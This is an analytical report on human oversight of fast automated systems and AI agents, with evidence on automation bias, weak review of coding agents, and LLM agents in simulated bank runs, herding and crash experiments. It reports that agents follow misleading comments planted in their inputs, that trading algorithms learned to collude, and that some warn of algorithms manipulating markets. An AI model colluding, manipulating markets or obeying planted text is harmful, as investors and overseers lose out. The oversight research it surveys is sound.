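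People may well miss those errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring tasks have both missed problems that an automated system failed to flag and followed its bad advice. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

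### People who oversee AI agents

Recent experiments on AI agents have found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

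Participants found and fixed 28% of these hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. When they missed a mistake, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for the problem.

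An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Field data show people checking less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers who decide whether to accept code from AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65%. The effort they put into their comments suggested that the rise came from habit rather than well-founded trust that the agents had improved.

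Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad actions get through. The Decoder reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run without any requests, and that the share rises with experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that poor user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned off approval requests, in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do, and some involved both.

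The volume of actions makes careful review impractical. If an agent proposed an action every ten seconds and each took 10.8 minutes to review, the time successful participants spent on a task, one reviewer could handle between five and six of the 360 actions in an hour. Most actions are much quicker to check than a piece of code, but even at one minute each, the reviewer would check only a sixth of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

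Most of this evidence comes from software work, where reviewers can usually take as much time as they want. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that research on AI oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks and theory. None of these studies tested whether a person could stop an agent during a market crash or a blackout.

### How much time does a person need?

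To stop a cascade, a person has to notice it, work out what is wrong, get permission to intervene and act, all before most of the damage is done. Suppose an alert operator needs one minute to notice, two to diagnose, half a minute to get permission and half a minute to act, for a total of four minutes. If she has permission in advance and may stop the process before she understands the fault, she needs a minute and a half.

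These figures are illustrative and probably optimistic. The Citigroup trader took 11 minutes to notice something was wrong and another three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order. AWS's engineers needed two and three-quarter hours from the first sign of trouble to switch off failover.

| Event | Time available | Four-minute response | Ninety-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia data centres, 2024 | 16 seconds from the first voltage dip to the main loss of load | Too late | Too late |
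| Spain, 2025 | 22 seconds from the Granada trip to the loss of synchronism | Too late | Too late |
| Flash crash, 2010 | About 3.5 minutes from a 3.9% fall in the Dow to the automatic pause | Too late | In time |
| Cryptocurrency crash, 2025 | About 25 minutes from Trump's post to the peak of liquidations | In time | In time |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes of runaway trading | In time for most of it | In time for nearly all of it |
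| Ohio, 2003 | About an hour from the first line failure to the wider cascade | In time | In time |

In Virginia and Spain, even an operator who noticed the problem at once would have needed half a minute just to act, longer than either event lasted. Prior authority makes the most difference in events like the flash crash, which last a few minutes. In the slower events, people had time for all four steps, but FirstEnergy's staff missed the problem and Knight's staff chose the wrong remedy.

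Whether a person can act in time also depends on when they first see a problem. An operator who became concerned about voltage in Spain at 12:03, when the first oscillation began, would have had half an hour instead of 22 seconds. An earlier warning can therefore help as much as a faster operator, though it is less certain and will produce more false alarms.

The arithmetic fits Bainbridge's 1983 recommendations. She thought a person could shut down a process that can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. When the time available is between these two, operators may be able to gain time with a response they have practised until it needs little thought.

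### What people can still do

People can set limits in advance, when they have days to decide, consult others and test the result. A limit like the one on Citigroup's New York desk works even if no one is watching. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar uses of human judgement, such as reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out and having the agent flag actions that can't be undone. But limits contain the mistakes of the people who set them, and they go out of date, as Citigroup's 15% threshold did. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble for operators.

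People can also stop a process that lasts for minutes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which people supervised an AI agent as it used websites containing dark patterns, design tricks that steer users into choices they didn't intend. The supervisors helped mainly by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer of the tricks than people who used the websites themselves. Eight reported switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly. Supervisors could tell that something looked wrong without understanding what it was, which is often enough if stopping is safe.

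People are better suited to deciding when to restart a system than whether to stop it, because the damage has usually paused by the time they consider a restart. An operator can spend half an hour gaining the understanding of the process that she lacked during the emergency. AWS's engineers waited until the rest of the system had recovered before they turned automatic failover back on. A slow restart can be disruptive, as when the Virginia data centres stayed off the grid for hours, but a delay is much more harmful for a market or a hospital's power supply than for a data centre with its own generators.

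### Training, displays and the authority to stop

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't feasible. A simple simulator can teach how a process normally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for solving problems as well as responses to known faults. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice.

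Some evidence suggests that skill and feedback help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that supervisors need to know the work and not just the tool. But participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Participants also improved between rounds, but because all of them saw their results, it is unclear whether the feedback or practice helped.

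The 2014 meta-analysis can't show how much training would help in an emergency, because none of its experiments exposed people to automation failures during training. Aircraft carriers offer better evidence that constant practice keeps people able to act quickly, but their crews still do much of the work by hand rather than spending most of their time watching a machine.

*Clearer displays* have produced less encouraging results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use an agent that browses the web. The person and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. Another 12 people then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work, and the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

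In a final test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Some had accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. The test could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or confidence. Faster detection could still be valuable in an event that lasts four minutes, if the display doesn't also make people overconfident.

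Companies can also ask for fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports Microsoft's view that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves a long run of changes without objection. Both proposals are sensible given the evidence on habit, but that evidence does not show how many more errors people would catch.

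Giving one person the authority to stop the system saves the time needed to get permission, and also the time needed for diagnosis if she may stop it first and investigate later. A legal duty to have someone supervise the machine saves none of this time unless it comes with that authority. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, such as the sailors who may halt a landing and Knight's lack of a procedure for disconnecting its router. Neither is a comparison of similar organisations with and without such authority.

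Authority to stop a system also does little good if the operator is afraid to use it. If a needless stop costs $10,000 and a missed failure costs $1 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above about 1%. At that threshold, about 99 of 100 stops would be unnecessary. If the employer blames the operator for each of them, she will soon start waiting until she is sure of a failure before she stops the system.

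## Do AI agents restore judgement or remove more of it?

People who supervise fast machines often notice mistakes late or not at all, so building judgement into the machine is an appealing alternative. A stop order set at $50 triggers a sale when the price falls that far, whatever the cause. An AI agent could read the news, decide that the price fell because of a false rumour, and keep the shares. If agents could do this reliably, firms could automate a decision without making it in advance, and much of the criticism of fixed rules would no longer apply.

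AI agents could bring judgement back to each decision and still make trading decisions less varied across the market. A thousand traders who read the same rumour will disagree, so some will buy while others sell, but a thousand agents built on the same model may all treat it as true. Researchers have begun to test both effects, mostly with simulated investors.

### Advice and trading

Some AI programs in finance only advise people. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) mentions Ant Group's assistant, which recommends investment products to tens of millions of users of the payment app Alipay, and an Intuit app inside ChatGPT that suggests credit products. The customer still decides, so these programs don't remove discretion, although many customers may follow the same suggestion.

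Other programs trade by themselves. The broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). That count doesn't measure how much money the agents control or how often they trade. Wang and Saxena also point out that builders copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds, so agents with different owners are more likely to react alike.

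*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), gives a much larger figure. It attributes 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithmic trading based on machine learning. That looks more like an estimate for all algorithmic trading, much of which follows fixed rules. Either way, the figure does not measure trading by agents built on language models.

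Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes the Financial Stability Board's warning that consistent, representative data on AI use are scarce, and that authorities know even less about firms they don't closely supervise.

### A fund that investors can leave

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests two kinds of AI in the same simulated crisis. In the simulation, 50 investors own a fund, and 30 of them can take their money out early. Leaving always pays 1. Staying pays more if the fund's investments are strong, but less if many others leave, because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out.

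The strength of the investments, θ, runs from 0 to 1. If nobody leaves, staying pays 2θ.

| Strength (θ) | Staying pays, if nobody else leaves | Staying pays, if the other 29 leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

An investor should leave at 0.4 and stay at 0.8, whatever the others do. Between 0.5 and about 0.77, the right choice depends on the others. At 0.6, for example, staying beats leaving only if fewer than 20 of them leave. A run in this range is unnecessary, because everyone would have earned more if they had all stayed.

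The first kind of AI was Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm that works by trial and error. Nobody tells it the rules of the game. It keeps a running estimate of what staying and leaving have paid at each level of θ, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. After each try, it updates that action's estimate with the formula

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest pay-off.

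It also sometimes picks an action at random, to find out whether it has missed something. Each group of 30 algorithms played 500,000 rounds.

At first the algorithms did well. They all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, so they left without good reason only in a narrow range of θ.

Then the researchers added the risk of default. At a strength (θ) of 0.8, if nobody else left, staying had paid a certain 1.60. Now it paid 2 with a probability of 80% and nothing with a probability of 20%. The average was still 1.60, so an investor who cared only about averages would have no reason to change her behaviour. But the algorithms now left at almost every strength, including levels at which staying paid better on average even if everyone else had gone. They settled on staying only when θ was 1, because default was then impossible.

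#### The hot stove

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid once will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose an algorithm correctly estimates that staying pays 1.60 at a strength of 0.8. A default pays nothing, so it lowers the estimate to 1.44. After five defaults in a row, the estimate is 0.94, below the certain 1 from leaving, and the algorithm starts to leave. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but with 25 levels of strength and 500,000 rounds, each level comes up roughly 20,000 times, so such a run is likely.

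Once the algorithm leaves, it gets no data on what staying would have earned. It can correct its estimate only when it picks staying at random, and the designers made these random picks rarer during training, from every round at the start to fewer than one in a hundred at the end. But if good luck makes the estimate too high, the algorithm keeps staying, and the results soon correct the estimate.

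The algorithms also make each other more likely to learn to leave. If the other 29 have left, staying at 0.8 pays either 1.31 or nothing, which averages about 1.05. If an algorithm's estimate is 1.05, a single default is enough to bring it below 1. Because a default hits every investor who stayed, many of them learn the same lesson in the same round and act together without copying or communicating with each other.

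The result depends on how the designers set up the learning. If each new pay-off had a weight of 1% instead of 10%, five defaults would lower the estimate only from 1.60 to about 1.52. Q-learning is also much simpler than the methods a large trading firm is likely to use, and Anand and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to interpret. It is harder to design around the broader problem that an algorithm learning from its own results has to lose money to find out when staying is safe. A firm will want to limit how often that happens.

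#### Algorithms that learn to collude

Learning algorithms can also coordinate profitably. Anand and colleagues contrast their runs with the work of Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who found that algorithms trading in a simulated market learned to collude. The algorithms earned more than competition would allow, although they didn't communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

Coordination made every investor in the fund poorer, but in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market it made the algorithms richer at the expense of whoever traded with them. Such collusion is only indirectly connected to fragility. It would matter most if the colluding firms were the ones that normally bought when prices fell, because they could hold back until sellers accepted a much lower price.

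### The same fund with language models

For the second kind of AI, Anand and colleagues used 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's language model R1 as investors. Each copy received the same description of the fund, including the pay-off formula, and chose once whether to stay or leave. The copies could weigh the circumstances, but they had no tools or long-term plans, so they were far from full AI agents.

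Default risk hardly affected the AI agents. They calculated the average pay-off, as a textbook investor would, with no history of losses to distort the calculation. They all left when the investments were weak and stayed when the investments were strong.

In the middle range, some copies of the model stayed and others left. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers used another language model to sort these texts. Copies stayed when they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. They left when they expected the others to play safe, considered both actions equally likely or prepared for the worst case. These stated beliefs matched the choices, though written reasoning may not be a complete record of what produced an answer.

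Identical copies with identical instructions disagreed because of tiny numerical differences between runs, which remained even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. These differences were enough to change the answer because several ways of reasoning about the others were equally defensible.

Anand and colleagues treat this unpredictability as a danger because nobody can tell beforehand how many investors will leave. But disagreement among investors also protects the fund. If 15 investors leave at a strength of 0.6, those who stay still earn about 1.07, more than those who left. A group that always acted together would be easier to predict but would sometimes cause the worst outcome.

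When each of the 30 copies received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, they all used the same rule and left if their estimate was below a threshold, as Danielsson and Uthemann's model predicts for institutions with separate estimates. At a true strength of 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

The paper's formula implies a threshold of about 0.57, so investors who follow it will abandon some funds that would have rewarded them for staying. Language models that reason well therefore still produce the runs that theory expects of rational people, though these are much less common than the Q-learning runs.

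### Fifteen depositors and a bank

Fu and colleagues got a much gloomier result with newer models. In their main experiment, 15 language-model depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. Depositors see the bank's condition one round late and can't communicate. If enough of them stay, the bank survives and those who stay to the end earn 11.4%.

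It failed in 27 of 35 runs, or 77%. In a similar experiment where lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans, the company defaulted in 83% of runs. No prompt told the models to cause trouble.

The repeated rounds partly explain the contrast with the fund. A fund investor chooses once, before anyone has left, while a depositor can watch the bank weaken and react. Each withdrawal is a sensible precaution that also gives depositors a reason to make the next one, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

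The choice of model mattered at least as much. The bank failed in all five runs with four of the seven models, but survived all five with DeepSeek's. Anand and colleagues used only a DeepSeek model, though an older one, so their calm investors may not be typical of language models. DeepSeek's model was also not calm in every experiment, since the company in the loan experiment defaulted in all five runs with it.

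The way Fu and colleagues recorded decisions may also have made failure more likely. Each depositor reported a probability of staying and of withdrawing, and the simulation used these to draw the action at random. A depositor that reported a 5% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once. If asked to choose between staying and withdrawing, the same depositor would probably have stayed every time.

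Fu and colleagues also set the bank near its tipping point, where the outcome depends on what depositors do, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. But when they repeated the experiment with four of the models and a financially stronger bank, the bank still survived only 3 of 20 runs.

#### Agents that tie their own hands

The failure rate fell from 77% to 26% in one version where the depositors could give up some of their freedom. They could form a coalition whose members promised to leave their money in the bank, and the simulation enforced the promise. Members could quit only after giving notice, and couldn't rejoin.

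Early promises seemed to matter most. Across the experiments, 82% of runs succeeded when participants had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, against 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Depositors who hadn't joined also became less likely to withdraw, which suggests that the promises reassured them and that early commitment wasn't just a sign of a calmer group.

In another version, the bank paid depositors for promising to stay. This helped less because the payments added to what the bank owed. Making coalitions available doesn't work for every model, since the bank still failed in all five runs with one of OpenAI's models.

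The agents used their judgement best when they chose early on to give up later discretion. Foucault and colleagues describe the same trade-off between commitment and flexibility, which weakens the idea that giving each agent more discretion makes the whole system safer.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

People sometimes ignore what they know and copy others, even when nobody is panicking. Suppose each investor can see what earlier investors did and receives a private clue, right two times out of three, about whether a share is worth buying. If the first two buy, a third with an unfavourable clue may reason that two favourable clues outweigh her own, and buy too. Everyone after her faces the same choice. In this situation, which economists call an informational cascade, they may all buy a bad share even though only the first two clues influenced the result.

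In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a study published by the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) ran a classic herding experiment on language models and compared the results with those of the finance professionals in the original experiment. The models followed their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades affected 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

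This is the most direct comparison between AI and people in these experiments, and the AI did better. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. They also found that models will herd if they are told to maximise profit and copying others is the most profitable choice. Real trading agents are quite likely to have such instructions.

Resisting the crowd also helps only if investors have different information. The experiment gave each participant a separate clue, but agents that all read the same news feed could ignore each other and still sell at the same moment.

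The experiment also doesn't cover a crisis. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the danger is greatest if agents defer to each other more under stress, and they write that no experiment has tested whether agents do this. The closest evidence is from Fu and colleagues' study, in which depositors became more likely to withdraw as the bank weakened. But those depositors were reacting to the bank's condition and couldn't see what any individual depositor had done, so the result doesn't distinguish deference from ordinary caution.

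Other laboratory markets make it hard to call language models rational in general. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that the models show many of the same patterns as human investors, but act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. That consistency could make prices fall faster, because people who expect a fall but don't get round to selling slow it down.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) tested language models in markets with six agents and 50 periods, and found that the models behaved very differently from one another. It argues that earlier experiments may have looked calm because they included too few kinds of agent, and that agents that adapt to one another do not necessarily make prices steadier.

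In conference slides also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu notes that Hansen and Lee's starting hypotheses allowed for programs either to show less human bias or to reflect it.

### When agreement helps and when it does harm

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens to prices when language models agree. They first measured how alike seven models are by having each respond to 64 trading situations. From each response, they removed the part that came from the gap between the share's price and its real value. The remainder was a kind of error, such as an overreaction to a recent trend.

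If these errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out in a large market. If σ² is the variance of one model's error, a measure of its typical size, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then the variance of the average error of N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more models join, but the second stays the same because it doesn't depend on N. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. A hundred independent models would have reduced the variance to about 0.0002, but these models could never reduce it by much more than half.

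More capable models made more similar errors. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, so buying from several suppliers may not provide the variety buyers hope for. But the 21 pairs in this test come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

Other work supports this. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Wang and Saxena cite another in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

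#### A market with good information

Ross and colleagues then simulated trading in a single share for 100 rounds. Its real value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were language models, which received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. The rest bought and sold at random.

The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the value. They bought when the share was cheap and sold when it was expensive, so their agreement supported a falling price, as standing buy orders do. When all the investors were language models, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The gap was smallest with the least capable of the three models, which placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

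Unsurprisingly, traders with a good estimate did better than traders who acted at random. Comparing the first group with people, or with a fixed rule to buy below the estimated value, would have been more informative about judgement. The test does show that similar reactions can make a market steadier if they oppose the disturbance.

#### A market with bad information

The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. If the estimate was 120, an agent that believed the comments would put the value at about 92 to 96 and sell at a price of 100 when it should have bought.

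When language models were the only investors, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Depending on the model, 42% to 68% of trades pushed the price towards the asset's real value, compared with all trades under mixed commentary. The damage increased with the share of language models in the market.

Risk therefore rose when the agents shared a source, the source was wrong in one direction, and they gave it more weight than better evidence. Adding more agents increased the risk, because each new one had read the same comments. If the agents had used different sources, some of them would have bought.

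The test has clear limits. The researchers ran each setting only three times. The comments also told the agents what to do, so the result partly measures how readily a model obeys text it reads. No human group took part, and people might also have believed eight unanimous comments.

#### A market that is already falling

Wang and Saxena let language models trade in a simulated crash about as large as the one in 2010. The price fell by 9.2% without the models and by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell. It is as if each percentage point of the fall led the agents to sell enough to lower the price by almost another half point, a loop gain of almost 0.5.

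These agents reacted much as the portfolio insurers did in 1987, although nobody had given them a selling rule. They could have decided that the fall was temporary, but they chose to sell, so their freedom to decide made no difference to the price. Experiments with false news also suggest that people could deliberately set off such selling.

### What simulated markets can and cannot establish

In a simulation, unlike in a real crash, researchers can run the same shock with and without agents, or change only the agents' information. Ross and colleagues could attribute the larger pricing errors to the misleading comments because those were the only thing they had changed, and Anand and colleagues could do the same for default risk.

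The usual test of a single trading agent is a backtest, in which the agent trades on past prices that stay the same whatever it does. If it sells $1 billion of shares, the recorded price doesn't move and no other fund has to sell. A backtest can therefore show whether an agent would have made money, but not whether its trades would have set off a fire sale.

Many studies are unreliable even about profit. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems that researchers had tested in backtests, simulations or live markets. Only 47 of the studies reported their assumptions about trading costs, and 48 reported how they handled companies that had since disappeared. An agent that trades often may look profitable only because the test left out trading costs.

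Simulated markets are least reliable for estimating how likely a cascade is and how large it would be, because the researchers choose how far the price moves when agents sell and how close the bank is to failure. They also usually fill the market with copies of one model, while a real market would contain several models as well as people and older programs. In a real market, price changes also affect other assets, and outside buyers can enter when shares look cheap.

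The people who instruct the agents are missing too. A firm might tell its agent never to sell more than a tenth of its holdings in a day, or might switch it off after a bad week. These choices could make identical models behave quite differently. If every firm gave its agent the same loss limit, different models could also behave alike.

These experiments show that the mechanism can work under conditions that a real market might or might not meet. None of them reconstructs a real market disruption caused by AI agents, whereas investigators of the 1987 and 2010 crashes had records of who sold and when.

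Even so, the experiments consistently showed that the AI's freedom to weigh the circumstances was a poor predictor of whether the system stayed stable. The investors' information, how they learned and whether they could make binding promises mattered more.

### What officials expect

Public authorities have worried mainly about speed and similarity. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that agents acting for ordinary bank customers could make runs faster, according to CNA's report of his November 2026 speech. In the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers still made each decision themselves. An agent that checks a bank's condition every minute would remove the delays in both noticing trouble and moving the money.

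How agents would affect a bank run depends on what customers tell them to do. Agents told to move savings to the best interest rate might drain a sound bank over a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. If they were told to leave insured deposits alone, they might be less likely than people to withdraw money in a panic, because they would still take the insurance limit into account. Anand and colleagues suggest that, to manage their own risk, financial institutions may need to find out whether and how their customers use AI.

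Barr also warned that a bank may be unable to confirm that an agent has the customer's permission to use an account. If the bank blocks every doubtful request during a run, it will lock out honest customers and may frighten others, but allowing them all would give up a chance to slow the withdrawals.

He also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. This danger is different from herding and closer to the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied. A regulator who encouraged firms to use more varied models to reduce herding would not necessarily prevent such manipulation.

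Some of the official concern about AI has little to do with agents. In the Federal Reserve's survey for its November 2026 stability report, 87% of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but the worries they mentioned were cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. The 87% figure therefore doesn't measure how many experts expect agents to cause a crash.

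According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the EU's advisers, describe such risks but also substantial benefits, including better decisions and risk management. Both could be right, since an agent may improve its owner's decisions on most days and still sell at the same time as everyone else's agents on the worst day.

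In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents at registered brokers, including some about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". To answer them from data, the SEC would have to know which orders came from agents, which model each agent used and what its owner had told it to do.

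## Do trading halts, kill switches and pre-set central bank support work?

Regulators can interrupt a crash without knowing which orders came from AI agents. An exchange can halt all trading when prices fall too far, a firm can switch off its own program, and a central bank can promise in advance to lend. In most of these arrangements, people choose a threshold beforehand and a fixed rule triggers the response. The rule may give people time to think, or it may only counter one automatic reaction with another.

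### How a trading halt works

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. The current version dates from 2013 and compares the S&P 500 share index with its previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
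| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive. In the earlier example, each round of selling took one second and the buyers needed five, so the price had fallen 12% before they could buy. A 15-minute halt triggered by a 7% fall would have stopped trading after about three seconds, and the buyers would have been ready when it resumed. Fifteen minutes is also long enough to read the news, find cash for a collateral payment or notice a mistaken order. But a halt doesn't change the rules that make funds sell, so a fund that exceeded its leverage cap before the halt still exceeds it afterwards.

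During a trading halt, people who need money immediately can't sell the halted shares. They may instead sell other assets in markets that are still open, spreading the fall in prices to those markets.

US exchanges introduced a rule for individual shares called limit up-limit down after the 2010 flash crash. It restricts trades to a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95. If shares offered at $95 remain unsold after 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

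### August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the single-share rule triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to a December 2015 research note by SEC staff. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because trading firms buy the fund when it is cheaper than those shares and sell the shares. That morning, trading in many of the shares had not opened or was paused. The firms couldn't work out what a fund's shares were worth and couldn't sell them to protect themselves, so they bid much less for the funds or stopped bidding. Stop orders were then filled at whatever bids remained. Two of the largest funds both track the S&P 500, yet at their lowest, one was about 8% below Friday's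 close and the other about 26%.

The market-wide halt never took effect. The published index still used Friday's prices for shares that had not opened, as it had in 1987, so it showed a fall of only about 5%.

Many of the pauses came while prices were recovering. When a fund restarted at far too low a price, buyers correcting the error soon pushed it to the top of its new price band, and the rule paused trading again. Exchanges later redesigned the restart auctions so that the price range widens in steps until buyers and sellers balance. Each pause gave people five minutes to think about one share or fund, but they needed hundreds of other prices to value it, and the rule had also paused trading in some of those securities.

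### January 2016: a rule that lasted four days

China's market-wide circuit breaker first applied on 4 January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. That day, the index reached the 5% threshold shortly after 1 p.m. and the 7% threshold less than ten minutes after trading resumed.

The same thing happened faster on 7 January. Before 10 a.m., the market had closed for the day after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying the breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins.

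China's thresholds gave investors good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The second halt was only two percentage points away, and after it nobody could sell until the next day. In the US, the gap is six points and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. Even an investor who used China's first halt to think carefully would probably have decided to sell.

The circuit breaker doesn't explain the whole fall, because investors were already worried about China's economy and currency, and about the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index rose about 2% on the first day without the rule, but fell more than 20% over January as a whole.

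### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The 7% halt took effect in the US on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The first three halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the fourth in the early afternoon. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days and never reached the 13% threshold.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. The exchanges run the system, so they had a stake in that conclusion, and nobody can observe the same four days without halts. On two of the days, prices fell much further after trading resumed. But investors had bad news to respond to, and a halt isn't supposed to stop prices from reflecting it. The important difference from China is that the US market reopened each time without a rush to the next threshold.

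### Why traders might sell before a halt

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues explain the magnet effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) without assuming that anyone panics. Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about the market than the other. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford.

While the market is open, an optimist who has borrowed to buy shares can limit her losses by selling a little whenever the price drops. She can't sell during a halt, and the price may be so much lower when trading resumes that she has lost more than she owns. She therefore has to repay her debt before the halt begins. The fund in the earlier leverage example had to sell only $8 million of shares after a 2% fall, but it would have to sell about $80 million to clear its debt before a halt.

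The pessimists have to buy those shares, and will pay only what they think is fair. Suppose the optimists think a share is worth $100, the pessimists think $90, and the price is $98 because the optimists have most of the money. As a halt approaches, the price has to move towards $90 even if there is no more bad news. Any bad news then lowers it further than usual. Chen and colleagues find that the circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and makes them more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt. Volatility rises most when the pessimists hold little of the wealth, because the price then starts close to the optimists' view and has further to fall.

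In this model, the market stays shut until the end of the day, as China's did after reaching its 7% threshold. A borrower has less to fear from a 15-minute halt. The model also leaves out much of what halts are meant to fix, such as mistaken orders and late collateral payments, so it can't establish whether a market is better off without halts.

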